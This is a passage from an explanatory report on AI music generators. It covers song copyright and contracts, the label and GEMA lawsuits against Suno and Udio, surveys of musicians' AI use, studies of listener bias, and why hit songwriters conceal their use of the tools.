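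That definition sets no minimum for the human share. *Songwriting 2.0*, a law review article, says that accompaniment generated by ordinary studio software, such as the automatic session players in Logic Pro, can make a song "partially AI". The societies license partly AI songs along with the rest of their catalogues, so a writer can collect royalties on a song even if nobody owns its AI-generated bridge. That writer has little reason to hide AI use from the society, but someone who generated the whole composition can collect royalties only by lying about it.

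### Four kinds of song

The table applies these rules to the uses that come up most often. It assumes that the human contributions are creative enough to qualify.

| | Composition | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Human lyrics and melody, AI demo | The writers own it, except for anything the generator added | Nobody owns the generated performance; a later recording by human players has its own full copyright |
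| AI-generated sample under a human rap | The rapper owns the words and the producer any music they wrote; nobody owns the sample's tune | Copyright covers the rap, human-made drums and creative arrangement, but not the sample alone |
| AI lead vocal on a human song | The writers own all of it | Copyright covers the human playing and creative production, but not the generated voice |
| Song generated from a prompt | Nobody owns it, unless the user wrote the lyrics, which the user then owns | Nobody owns it, unless the user edited it creatively, and then only the edits |

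Nobody owns the recording of an AI demo, but the writer loses almost nothing because the recording has no market. That changes if the writer releases it, as Jack Tempchin did with *The Magic Mirror*. A stranger who copied one of those tracks would still need permission to use Tempchin's composition, but Tempchin might have no claim over the recording. AI-generated additions to a demo can also end up in the final song. One minor chord in a bridge is too slight to matter, but a new chorus melody could be the most valuable part of the composition.

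Rap producers who build a song on an AI-generated horn loop give up more rights. Another producer could extract the loop from the finished record with a stem separator and use it in a different song, as long as none of the rap or drums came with it. A producer who chops the loop into a new pattern has a better claim, but only to the pattern. A producer who hums the horn line and uploads it to the generator should own the tune.

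Of the four, the AI vocal has the least certain ownership. If Suno generates the performance from typed lyrics, no human sang it. But if a singer records the whole vocal and uses software to change only the tone of the voice, the singer's phrasing and timing remain. The Office's reasoning about Kashtanova's drawing suggests the singer would own what remains of the performance. Fawaz, who had Suno turn his own singing into a polished vocal, might fall between these two cases, depending on how much of his delivery remained.

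Xania Monet's songs are an exception even to the last row. Telisha Jones writes their words, so she owns the words, and nobody may copy a whole song without her permission. Someone could still take a melody that Suno generated and put other words to it. Jones can earn money from the songs regardless, because services can pay for a track even if nobody could sue over copies of it.

### What writers and producers promise

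A writer who signs a song over to a publisher, or a producer who delivers a track to a label, normally promises that the work is original and infringes nobody's rights, and that they are free to sell it. Lawyers call these promises warranties. Contracts usually also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses if a warranty proves false. The wording varies, and newer contracts may address AI directly.

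Suppose a writer generates a chorus melody with Suno and sells the song to a publisher for $20,000 without disclosing this. A year later, another act releases a song with the same chorus melody. The publisher sues, but its claim to the melody fails after the other side obtains the writer's Suno history. The publisher has lost its legal costs and part of what it thought it had bought, and it may try to recover both from the writer.

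The writer could reply that the song was original because nobody had copied it, which might work if that is all "original" means. The promise to transfer the copyright is harder to defend, because the melody had no copyright to transfer. A paid Suno plan gives the user permission to sell the track, but Suno cannot grant a copyright that doesn't exist.

Producers face a similar difficulty with samples. A contract may require them to list every sample so that the label can clear it. An AI-generated sample isn't taken from an existing record, so a producer could leave it off the list without feeling dishonest, and the label would then believe it owned every sound on the track. If the label knows beforehand, it can accept the gap in its ownership, pay less, or have a musician replace the part.

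Co-writers have an interest in knowing about AI use too. In copyright law, a joint author has to contribute something that copyright can protect, although songwriters can agree on any split they like. Someone who brings a generated melody to a session and takes a third of the song may be getting that share for something nobody owns. Hitmakers have another reason to hide their use of AI, because competitors who knew which parts were generated could copy them.

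### Whether the developers trained their generators lawfully

Ownership of a song does not depend on how the generator was trained. A writer can own a melody even if the company behind the demo software broke the law when training it.

In June 2024 the three major label groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York for copying recordings to train their models. The first complaint against Suno named 560 recordings. Suno conceded that its training data "presumably included" recordings the labels own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. The main dispute is therefore whether the law allowed the copying.

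Suno and Udio rely on fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the material
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the defendant took
- the effect on the market for the work.

On the first factor, Suno cites two California rulings about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training of a chatbot "spectacularly" transformative, partly because its output didn't resemble the books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge also ruled for the AI company, but thought that a flood of competing works could defeat fair use if authors proved the harm. The labels make the same argument about music, saying that the generators' songs compete with the recordings the developers copied.

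Some producers who generate soul loops would otherwise have paid to license a record, which gives the labels a concrete example of lost business. Suno can answer that anyone may imitate the sound of a recording, and that losing business to a lawful imitation isn't the kind of harm copyright prevents. That answer is weaker if Suno had to make millions of copies of recordings to build its generator.

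In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defense of an AI company that had copied legal material from the publisher Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The ruling encourages the labels, whose trade body had backed Thomson Reuters, but it doesn't bind the courts in Massachusetts or New York. The AI company in that case had also built a direct rival to the publisher's research service, whereas a music generator makes new songs of many kinds.

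### The settlements and the cases that remain

Universal settled first, with Udio in autumn 2025. Warner then settled with both Udio and Suno. Udio also signed a licensing agreement with Merlin, which represents independent labels, according to WBUR. Universal is still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing both companies. The settlements give Udio and Suno licensed music for new models, but they don't establish whether the earlier training was lawful.

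Artists got a clearer view of that training in June 2026, when The Atlantic released a tool for searching a collection of more than 21 million tracks used to train AI. SZA wrote that she had found 238 of her songs, including some she believed were unreleased. She told musicians who support the technology that nothing they said could make it acceptable to her, and asked why it drew disproportionately on Black music. Kenny Beats wrote of Suno's staff, "I can't imagine being proud to earn a paycheck obliterating the work" of artists. Paste reports that The Atlantic got generators to produce songs strongly resembling hits by Michael Jackson, Ed Sheeran and Chuck Berry.

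A match in the tool doesn't prove that a particular company trained on a particular song. But Suno very likely trained on songs by a star like SZA, since the company said in 2024 that it had trained on essentially all the music files of reasonable quality it could find on the open internet. It has probably also trained on songs by the hitmakers who use it for demos, without asking or paying them.

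The labels gained access to Suno's training data and used Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings, to find their own recordings in it. In May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the Suno case. Sony tried to add 30,442 to the Udio case, which then covered 333. Both judges refused, mainly to keep the cases manageable, so the labels filed new suits. Sony sued Udio again in New York over about 30,000 tracks, as Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks* reports. Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

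A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, so the maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and just over $9 billion for 60,202, which is more than Suno's valuation of $5.4 billion. Courts can award far less, but a risk of that size strengthens the labels' position in any negotiation.

In their new suit against Suno, the labels also say the company ripped songs from YouTube by getting around the site's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to downloading. Suno admits in its answer that it took training audio from YouTube with a download program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). The labels' claim that Suno got around the cipher could survive even if the training itself was fair use.

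Suno's new v6 models have not ended its dispute with the labels. According to a Taiwanese news report, *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), the labels call v6 "fruit of the poisonous tree" because Suno trained it partly on data from people using the older models. Suno replies that it used licensed music, user activity and its own accumulated knowledge, and that it doesn't aim to imitate anyone's work. If the labels are right, switching to the latest version doesn't guarantee a songwriter a lawfully trained tool, which matters more now that some chart rules require licensed tools.

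No American court had decided by early December 2026 whether training a music generator is fair use. The judge in the first Suno case has set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions that could decide it, and Suno has asked him to pause the second case until he rules on them, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several others have also filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

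### The Munich ruling

GEMA, the German collecting society, sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and won in the Munich Regional Court on 31 July 2026. Suno had trained its v3.5 and v4 models on all six.

GEMA's staff gave Suno each song's lyrics, its title and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song. Some of the results matched the originals so closely and at such length that the court ruled out coincidence. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* says the judges concluded that the model had memorised the songs, and that a memorised song counts as a copy even if the model contains no audio file of it. They compared this memorisation to a compressed format such as MP3, according to The Freelance's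 *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

European law allows copying for text and data mining, which means analysing works for patterns. The court accepted that this exception could cover the preparation of training data, but not the lasting copies inside the model. Suno also failed to qualify because it had got around YouTube's barrier and therefore lacked lawful access to the songs. The judges considered the four American fair use factors and rejected that defence too. The ruling won't bind the judge in Massachusetts, and the evidence of memorisation made GEMA's case easier than one about training alone.

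The judgment is not final. Suno says it rests on a "fundamental mischaracterization" of the technology and is considering an appeal, according to Green's *Humans 1, AI 0* (2026). The number of attempts is an obvious point to challenge, since 176 tries look more like a determined search than ordinary use. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty, a British court had taken the opposite view of what a model contains. Another Munich ruling for GEMA, against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, is under appeal, and the Danish society Koda has a claim pending against Suno.

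The Munich court held Suno responsible for the infringing outputs, not the people who typed the prompts, which is the most reassuring part of the decision for songwriters. Writers who use their own lyrics are also much less likely to trigger a memorised song than GEMA's staff, who used the original words. But GEMA generated those tracks as evidence. If a label released an accidental copy of "Daddy Cool", the song's owners could still sue the label, which would then turn to the contract and the writer's promise that the work was original.

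## How many professionals use music generators

In its account of the Rolling Stone article, The Decoder cites a survey in which seven out of ten producers, engineers and songwriters used AI tools at least occasionally, and one in five regularly. These figures are not a good measure of what Lauren Christy and Michelle Lewis describe, because the most common use in that survey was repairing recordings. Other surveys of musicians have found totals from 25% to 87%, depending on who answered and what counted as AI.

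### Who answered

The seven-in-ten figure comes from a survey that Sonarworks commissioned from the recording magazine Sound On Sound. Sonarworks makes software for correcting speakers and headphones and also sells an AI vocalist. Sound On Sound's *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey* was open to anyone and invited producers worldwide to take five to eight minutes to answer questions for a chance to win headphones. In *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, Inglis is confident that the results are representative because over 70% of the respondents are working professionals with more than a decade's experience. But they are not necessarily typical, since people with no interest in AI had less reason to answer. According to Sonarworks, only 13.7% of respondents, or about 160 people, were mainly songwriters.

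LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) covers 1,241 people from the community around LANDR, which sells automatic mastering. Customers who master songs with its software already use AI. The survey by Moises and Water & Music also drew mostly on Moises's own users. Tracklib (2025) has the opposite interest, because it sells samples from human recordings and gains if producers distrust generated ones. Pirate, which rents out studios, surveyed 1,141 musicians in Britain, the United States and Germany in 2023, according to Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results*.

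Collecting societies have less at stake in how many of their members use AI, although they want governments to regulate it. The German and French societies, GEMA and SACEM, ran the largest survey. The other surveys are APRA AMCOS's *AI and Music* (2024) from Australia and New Zealand, Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025) from Finland, and SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) from Spain.

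Their samples aren't random either. APRA AMCOS has over 119,000 members, so fewer than 4% of them answered. Teosto and SGAE both report a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that covers only the chance variation in a random sample. It doesn't account for bias from members with strong feelings about AI, who were probably more likely to respond.

The table lists the surveys roughly by date. Where an organisation gave the narrower figure only as a share of AI users, the last column converts it to a share of all respondents.

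| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample and recruitment | Any use of AI | Closest figure for generating music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 2023 | 1,141 musicians from its studio community | 25% had tried AI in their productions | – |
| GEMA and SACEM | Late 2023 | 14,795 members | 35% had used AI in their work with music | 11% in creative work of any kind |
| APRA AMCOS | May–June 2024 | 4,274 members, online | 38% had used AI in their work with music | About 3% had prompted complete songs |
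| SGAE | December 2024–January 2025 | 1,257 members, invited by email | 34% had used AI in their work with music | About 14% had used Suno |
| Teosto | December 2024–January 2025 | 1,108 people, through emails to all members, partner organisations and social media | 47% had used AI in relation to music | 6% had created a complete song |
| LANDR | September–October 2025 | 1,241 people from its own community | 87% use AI somewhere in their workflow | 29% use song generators |
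| Moises and Water & Music | November–December 2025 | 1,525 musicians, about 80% through Moises | 67% in the past year, and 78% of professionals | About 16% had generated full songs from text |
| Tracklib | Published November 2025 | 1,734 producers | 32% currently use AI in production | 6% use fully generative tools |
| Sonarworks | Published February 2026 | 1,194 people, by open invitation with a prize draw | About 70% at least occasionally, and 20% regularly | 20.9% use composition tools |

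Some of these numbers have been misreported. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) gives 29% for GEMA and SACEM, whose original result was 35%, and 48% for Pirate, whose original result was 25%.

### From noise removal to whole songs

LANDR asked about 52 ways to use AI in making or promoting music, including designing cover art, so the 87% figure is unsurprising. In Spain, the most popular tool was ChatGPT, which 67% of AI users had tried and which generates text rather than audio. In the Sonarworks survey, 58% used AI to restore audio and 38% used mixing assistants. An engineer who removes hum from a guitar track and a songwriter who asks a chatbot for a rhyme both count as AI users in surveys like these, though neither has used a music generator.

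The totals also combine regular users with people who have only experimented. Among the AI users in the APRA AMCOS survey, 15% had tried it only once and another 51% used it rarely. Teosto found that four out of five people who used AI in making music used it "very little" or "fairly little". Use also varies by genre. More than half of the Australian and New Zealand members who worked in hip-hop, electronic music or production music had used AI in some way, against 38% of all members. That is consistent with Young Guru's estimate for sample-based hip-hop but doesn't test it, because the figure could include rappers who used AI only for a video.

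The most relevant figure for hitmakers seems to be the 78% of professionals in the survey by Moises and Water & Music, against 60% of hobbyists. But the survey counts as a professional anyone who earns some money from music and doesn't identify as a hobbyist, so a singer who plays two weddings a year could qualify. In the Finnish results, people who depended more on music for a living did not appear keener on AI. Among people who weren't using AI, 80% of those whose main income was music said they would rather not, or definitely would not, use it to make music in future, compared with 74% of those who earned only a supplementary income from music.

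### How many had generated music

Only the narrower figures, which range from 3% to 29%, are relevant to what Rolling Stone reported. Even among LANDR's customers, about seven in ten were not using a song generator.

None of the survey questions quite matches what hitmakers are said to do. APRA AMCOS, Moises and Water & Music all asked about songs generated from text. Christy supplied her own lyrics and chords, and Nashville writers upload voice memos, so they might not have chosen that option. A better match in the Moises survey may be "accompaniment / backing track generation", which 40% of AI users, or about 27% of the whole sample, had tried. But that would also include guitarists who wanted a track to practise solos over.

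SGAE's figure has the opposite weakness, since it includes anyone who had used Suno for anything connected with music, even once to try it out. Only 2% of the Spanish sample had made a complete production based on AI. LANDR's 29% includes people who generate just a vocal or an instrument. The Sonarworks survey's category of "composition tools" might include software that only suggests chords.

There is even less evidence on AI-generated samples. In the APRA AMCOS survey, 24% of those who used AI creatively had used it to "find and generate" samples, or about 3% of all respondents. An unknown number of them were only searching for existing recordings.

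The age of the surveys matters at least as much as their wording. When GEMA and SACEM surveyed their members in 2023, experts interviewed for the same study said generators could produce only 30 or 60 seconds of music, too little for a full demo. According to Charlie Harding's interviews, serious uptake in Nashville came in the second half of 2025, after all the collecting societies had finished their fieldwork. Every survey in the table predates Suno's v5.5 and v6.

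Two organisations that repeated their surveys found AI use rising. According to APRA AMCOS, Teosto's earlier survey found that 21% of musicians had used AI in making music. By the winter of 2024–25, Teosto's figure was 35%. Tracklib's total rose from 25% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. These figures cover every kind of AI, and the respondents weren't the same each time, but a society that repeated its survey now would presumably find more than 3% or 6% of its members generating whole songs.

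### Whether people would admit it

All these figures depend on what musicians were willing to say. In Pirate's survey, 53% said that worry about their audience's reaction would stop them from declaring their use of AI. In the Sonarworks survey, only 6% said they would prefer to conceal it.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Most people in the Sonarworks survey chose either full transparency or "situational disclosure", which Inglis explains as acknowledging AI use if asked. A songwriter who sends a Suno demo to a publisher and isn't asked about it can therefore belong to the honest 94% without telling anyone. Many respondents were also thinking of noise removal, which few people would bother to hide.

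Anonymity should make it easier for survey respondents to tell the truth, but some still have reasons to hide their AI use. Someone who has promised a publisher that a song is original may not trust the anonymity, especially if they have to leave an email address to enter a prize draw. Others may not want to admit to themselves that they use AI. Only 13% of the Finnish respondents thought AI-generated content could be real art, and a composer who shares the majority's view may well decide that generating a chorus doesn't count as using AI. Those who use AI unknowingly, as Kenny Chesney did, can't report it. Surveys may also overstate use, since customers of an AI company may want to appear more advanced than they are.

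### How a list experiment works

Social scientists use list experiments to estimate how common an embarrassing practice is without asking anyone to confess. Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 songwriters into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I played a concert last month" and "I own a banjo". The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "In the past year I pitched a song with an AI demo and didn't say so." Songwriters in both groups report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

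Suppose the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.1. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should account for about 1.8 in both. The fifth statement must account for the rest:

estimated rate = 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, or 30%.

A songwriter who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they use music generators, because the three could be any of the five items. If the answers imply that 30% of songwriters use them, and 12% of a separate group say yes when asked directly, the researchers can estimate that 18% use them but won't admit it.

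The method assumes that people count honestly and that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. The researchers also need harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person, because anyone who answers "five" gives the secret away.

Privacy also costs precision. If the counts in each group typically vary by about one from the average, the margin of error on the 30% is

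1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points either way. A direct question to 2,000 people who all told the truth would have a margin of about two. With 100 songwriters in each group, the margin for the list experiment grows to 28 points, and the estimate becomes "somewhere between 2% and 58%". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study hitmakers, because there may not be 2,000 of them to ask, and persuading even 200 to take part would be an achievement.

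The percentages in the table all come from people's direct answers about themselves. It is unclear whether anyone has tried a list experiment on musicians. One would be feasible with ordinary members of a collecting society, since APRA AMCOS got more than 4,000 replies, and it would at least show how much direct answers understate use.

### What the streaming services count

People making the same arguments often cite a different set of numbers, streaming services' reports of how many of the songs they receive are wholly AI-generated. Deezer's share rose from 44% of daily uploads in April 2026 to 50% by July, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. In October, Wendel (2026) put the number at nearly 90,000 tracks a day, which is more than half of all deliveries on peak days, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

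People hardly listen to wholly AI tracks. They account for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, which found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked plays to collect royalties. If the same proportion still holds, real listening could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Similarly, wholly AI songs make up more than a third of uploads to Apple Music but under 0.5% of listening.

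Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports newer Deezer data showing that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one wholly AI track in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users in a separate poll thought they had none. AI tracks could still be a very small share of these people's music. If everyone's library held 500 songs and AI tracks were spread at random, 57% of people would have at least one even if only about one song in 600 was AI-generated. The figure is good evidence that listeners don't recognise these tracks, and it fits with their tiny share of listening.

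We can't infer much about hit songwriters from any of this. One person with a script can upload thousands of tracks in a week, while a successful writer might have a dozen songs released in a year. Deezer also counts only wholly AI recordings. That excludes raps over AI-generated samples, and Deezer's daily total would be the same even if every song on the Hot 100 were a human recording of a Suno demo.

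Las Nenas is a virtual Spanish group with AI-composed music and human lyrics. In January 2025, its makers told SGAE's researchers that musicians could already be recording their own versions of songs composed by AI, and that there would be no way to prove it.

### The top of the profession

Hitmakers are too few to noticeably affect the results of any of these surveys. Only about 12% of the Spanish sample had ever earned more than €7,000 in royalties in a year. In Finland, 176 of the 1,108 respondents lived mainly from music, and most of those had presumably never written an international hit. If a survey of 1,500 musicians included ten hitmakers, the overall result would be less than one percentage point higher if all ten used generators than if none did. A finding that 6% of producers use fully generative tools is therefore compatible with almost any rate of use among hitmakers, as is the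 Rap Fame survey's finding that most semi-professional rappers use no AI.

The remaining evidence is testimony, which is fairly strong for demos. It comes from people at different points between writing a song and recording it. Christy and Maggie Reaves made AI demos for major artists, the publisher Eric Olson encourages his writers to use Suno, Dustin Lynch's manager confirmed that such demos arrive, and Joe Nichols recorded a song after hearing one. These people have different interests, and it would be odd for all of them to describe a practice that was rare. There is much less testimony about generated audio on finished hits, mostly Young Guru's estimate and David Baron's firm belief.

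Press interviews can't show what percentage of professionals use music generators, no matter how many there are. Reporters look for people with something to tell, so they have little reason to interview a songwriter who has never used Suno.

A large music publisher could probably estimate how many professionals use music generators more accurately than any survey so far. It knows which songs it pitched last year and who wrote them, so it could ask those writers, in confidence, how they made each demo.

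## Why hitmakers keep quiet

Songwriters who would answer a publisher's questions in confidence may still refuse to talk to a reporter. Rolling Stone attributes their silence to fear of a public backlash, according to The Decoder. That explanation fits singers better than songwriters and producers, most of whom the public couldn't name. Songwriters probably have more to fear from the few people who decide whose songs get recorded.

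### Public anger

The Decoder presents Teddy Swims as a cautionary tale because he talked about using AI at South by Southwest Sydney in late 2025. Tone Deaf, an Australian music site, gives the fullest account. Swims uses AI to restyle new songs, and also runs songs that are four or five years old through it to find out whether he was right to think them special. In his boldest example, he described having his producer use what he called "my AI voice" to change a word of the vocal on a song due out the following week, and said "you wouldn't even tell the difference".

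Swims was less keen on wholly AI music. He wasn't "super pumped" about AI artists, according to MusicRadar, and his manager, Luke Conway, wanted streaming services to pay them less than real artists. The Decoder reports that Swims faced heavy criticism anyway, but it gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how heavy. Tone Deaf, MusicRadar and Complex's *Teddy Swims Admits to Sometimes Using AI to Make Music* don't mention any anger, perhaps because their articles appeared before it began.

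There is no sign that the criticism hurt Swims's career much. *Teddy Swims Says He Uses AI to Make Music* (Alston, 2025) reported the admission at about the time his hit "Lose Control" went Diamond, the American award for ten million sales and equivalent streams. That total had built up over years, so it doesn't show how listeners reacted that month. *Teddy Swims Says Becoming a Father Has Taught Him to Be ‘Present’* (Simpson and Garibaldi, 2026) described him as still touring in July 2026 and in a partnership with the drinks brand White Claw, which evidently didn't think his name would put customers off. Showing harm would require comparing his weekly streams before and after the talk with those of similar singers. But songwriters deciding whether to return a reporter's call have seen the angry comments and not Swims's royalty statements.

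The music magazine Pitchfork gave Tyga's album *$tarface* 0.0, its lowest possible score, in a review centred on his admission that he had used AI. Pitchfork's news director, Alex Suskind, said in an interview carried by KVPR (2026) that Tyga had at first firmly denied using AI. The reviewer may have been punishing the use of AI or the denial, or may have disliked the record.

### How much listeners mind

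In spring 2026 Michigan Public carried a report on polling by Luminate, an entertainment data company. The share of people comfortable with AI in music minus the share uncomfortable with it fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, and it fell especially sharply among young people. About a third of people were indifferent. If everyone else took a side, roughly 43% were uncomfortable and 23% comfortable in November, so those who were uncomfortable were the largest group but not a majority.

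People disliked music made entirely by AI more than partial uses such as AI-written lyrics or AI vocals, and were least comfortable with new songs that imitate a particular artist. A human recording of a song that began as an AI demo is even less like the music they object to, and they might not count it as AI music at all. Luminate didn't ask why opinions had changed, but its analyst Audrey Schomer suspects that musicians' campaigns are influencing their fans, and that young people worry about AI taking their jobs.

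Someone who objects to AI music in a poll may still enjoy an AI song, so researchers test the effect of a label by playing the same music under different descriptions. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) split 178 people into three groups and played each person 18 instrumental excerpts, all made by the AI generators Suno or Stable Audio. People who thought they were hearing film soundtracks rated how much they liked the music at 3.18 out of 5 on average. Those who were told it was AI rated it 2.88. The third group, who had to guess which excerpts were AI, rated the music 2.87, so suspicion lowered the ratings about as much as a label did.

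The 0.3-point penalty is about half the 0.59 points by which listeners preferred Suno's excerpts to the other generator's. When the researchers adjusted for people's personalities and general attitudes to AI, the penalty shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible values ran from just below zero to 0.43, so there may be no penalty, or one larger than 0.3.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played eight piano clips to 300 Americans. Human composers had written four and software the other four, but the labels "Human" and "AI" didn't depend on who had composed the piece. Listeners imagined a story during 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They also sensed less intention to communicate in the AI-labelled clips, which may explain the difference. *The human touch and the algorithmic mind*, a master's thesis with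 93 participants, similarly found that an AI label lowered ratings of authenticity, creativity and emotional connection more than ratings of audio quality. A singer who sells songs as confessions might therefore lose more by admitting AI use than a producer known for a good drum sound.

Other experiments found no penalty. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one by Suqi Chia and colleagues, who played the choruses of eight Suno pop songs to 64 students in Singapore. The AI label didn't reduce liking, and students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when they saw it. The sample was small, and the researchers had asked Suno for "happy and chill" songs, which give listeners little reason to think about the singer's life. But pop songs with singing are closer to chart music than piano pieces are.

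Genre may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), disclosure didn't lower ratings of electronic dance music. In a second experiment, which included pop, listeners rated the AI songs above the human ones, but disclosure reduced their wish to hear a song again and the amount they would pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from August 2026, also concludes that the bias depends on the music, citing an experiment in which it affected human-sounding classical excerpts but didn't consistently affect electronic ones. Stammer and colleagues found no difference between genres, but they had so few listeners that they could easily have missed one.

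A hit may depend more on people's willingness to share a song than on whether they like it. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. After listening for a minute, people rated the same song as highly with an AI label as with a human one, according to the university's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). But they remained 15–25% less willing to endorse the song when it was labeled AI. In the study itself, *Liking Without Endorsing*, endorsement includes replaying and sharing. "They like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it," Poe said. The songwriters who tell Michelle Lewis in private that generators are "kind of awesome" also avoid being seen to like AI.

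A loss of that size could keep a song off the charts, if people do what they say. But these experiments mostly labelled the music as either AI or human, while most hitmakers would be admitting only to partial use of AI. Partial use is also hard to hear. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) included melodies that people and AI had made together, and its 71 musically trained listeners could barely tell whether people, AI or both had composed any of the excerpts. Hitmakers can therefore expect most listeners not to notice, but these studies don't show how people would react to learning that a favourite song began as a Suno demo.

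### Peers and employers

On 23 February 2026, a month before the Rolling Stone article, seven people published *Say No to Suno* (Gubitz, Lindvall and colleagues, 2026), an open letter asking the music community to reject Suno. The signatories, who included the heads of the Music Artists Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, called Suno a "brazen smash and grab", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch 'Say No to Suno' campaign*. They argued that Suno took the world's music without permission and now competes with the people who made it, according to the summary in Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden*.

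The signatories also complained that AI songs dilute "the royalty pools of legitimate artists". Spotify and several other services divide royalties according to each artist's share of all streams, so every play of an AI track leaves slightly less for everyone else. This is a good argument against flooding Spotify with generated songs, but it doesn't apply to demos, which nobody streams. The letter's call to reject Suno still makes no exception for demos, so a songwriter who uses Suno only for demos is going against it. A reader who commented under the letter had done something similar. He had uploaded ten punk songs that he had never got past a rough acoustic demo, and he called the result "amazing".

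A later letter was milder. In June, 31 organisations demanded that AI companies and rights holders get artists' consent, but accepted that AI can "create new opportunities for music", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. AXS TV lists Songwriters of North America, which Lewis co-founded, among the signatories. Songwriters' representatives may be less hostile to AI than a nervous member might expect.

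Individual stars can be harsher, and they are the songwriters' customers. SZA wrote in June 2026 that musicians who support AI music are "disgusting" (Laurent, *SZA calls out AI music*, 2026). A writer who praised Suno in an interview would risk losing the chance to work with her. The country stars Jason Aldean, Riley Green and Charley Crockett spoke out after the success of Breaking Rust (Whiskey Riff, *Zach Bryan Weighs In On AI Songwriting*, 2025). They were objecting to a wholly AI act and might not mind an AI demo of a good song, but a Nashville writer has little to gain by asking them.

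Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, yet their own artists may be choosing songs from Suno demos. A writer who says so publicly embarrasses a label that might be about to release the song. The "honor system" probably suits the labels too, because executives who know a demo was made with Suno must either turn down a song they want or accept help from a company their employer is suing. Admitting to using Suno should be less awkward at Warner, which has settled with the company.

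### Contracts and trade secrets

Writers who kept a generated melody have a legal reason to stay quiet, because by admitting it they could lose their claim to the melody and reveal that they broke a promise to their publisher. Writers who used Suno only to arrange a finished song have much less to fear, so legal risk can't explain why they hide those demos, unless they are unsure what the generator added or don't know the rules.

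In an interview with the hip-hop magazine Vibe on 6 August 2026, a week after *$tarface* came out, Tyga admitted using AI and gave a different reason for keeping quiet about it. AfroTech quotes him as saying he had never talked about it because doing so is "similar to a magician explaining how he does his tricks". Producers who spent weeks finding an obscure record to sample also had good reason not to name it, since a rival could have bought the same record.

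The comparison with a magician has two weaknesses. First, the audience at a magic show knows there is a trick, whereas someone listening to a guitar solo normally assumes that a guitarist played it. Second, a magician can keep his method secret without lying, but by Suskind's account Tyga had told people who suspected him of using AI that they were wrong.

It is also unclear how much hitmakers have to protect. Anyone can subscribe to Suno, so the valuable secret would have to be a way of using it, such as a set of prompts. According to Michigan Public, Timbaland, who is as open about AI as any famous producer, asked a Rolling Stone writer not to publish his prompts because he feared he might not hold a copyright in them. Other producers may be hiding how easy the work has become, since a client who pays several thousand dollars for a track might offer less after learning that the string section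 took thirty seconds to generate.

### Why silence pays

All these reasons can be put into one comparison. Silence is the cheaper choice when

chance of discovery × cost of being caught < cost of admitting it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a songwriter would lose $10,000 worth of work by admitting to AI use and $40,000 if someone exposed it later. If the chance of exposure is 5%, silence costs $2,000 on average, far less than admitting it. Admitting it costs less only when the chance of exposure is above 25%. For a demo that a few people hear and then file away, the real chance may be well below 5%.

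The cost of admitting it probably also depends on how many others have done so. A newspaper could run a story about the first songwriter to admit using Suno, but hardly about the hundredth. Suppose 100 writers use it and the $10,000 loss is shared equally among those who admit it. If they all did, each would lose $100, which is much less than the average cost of $2,000 each faces if everyone keeps quiet. But the first to admit it would lose $10,000 if nobody followed. Once five have admitted it, a sixth would lose only $1,667 and would be better off joining them.

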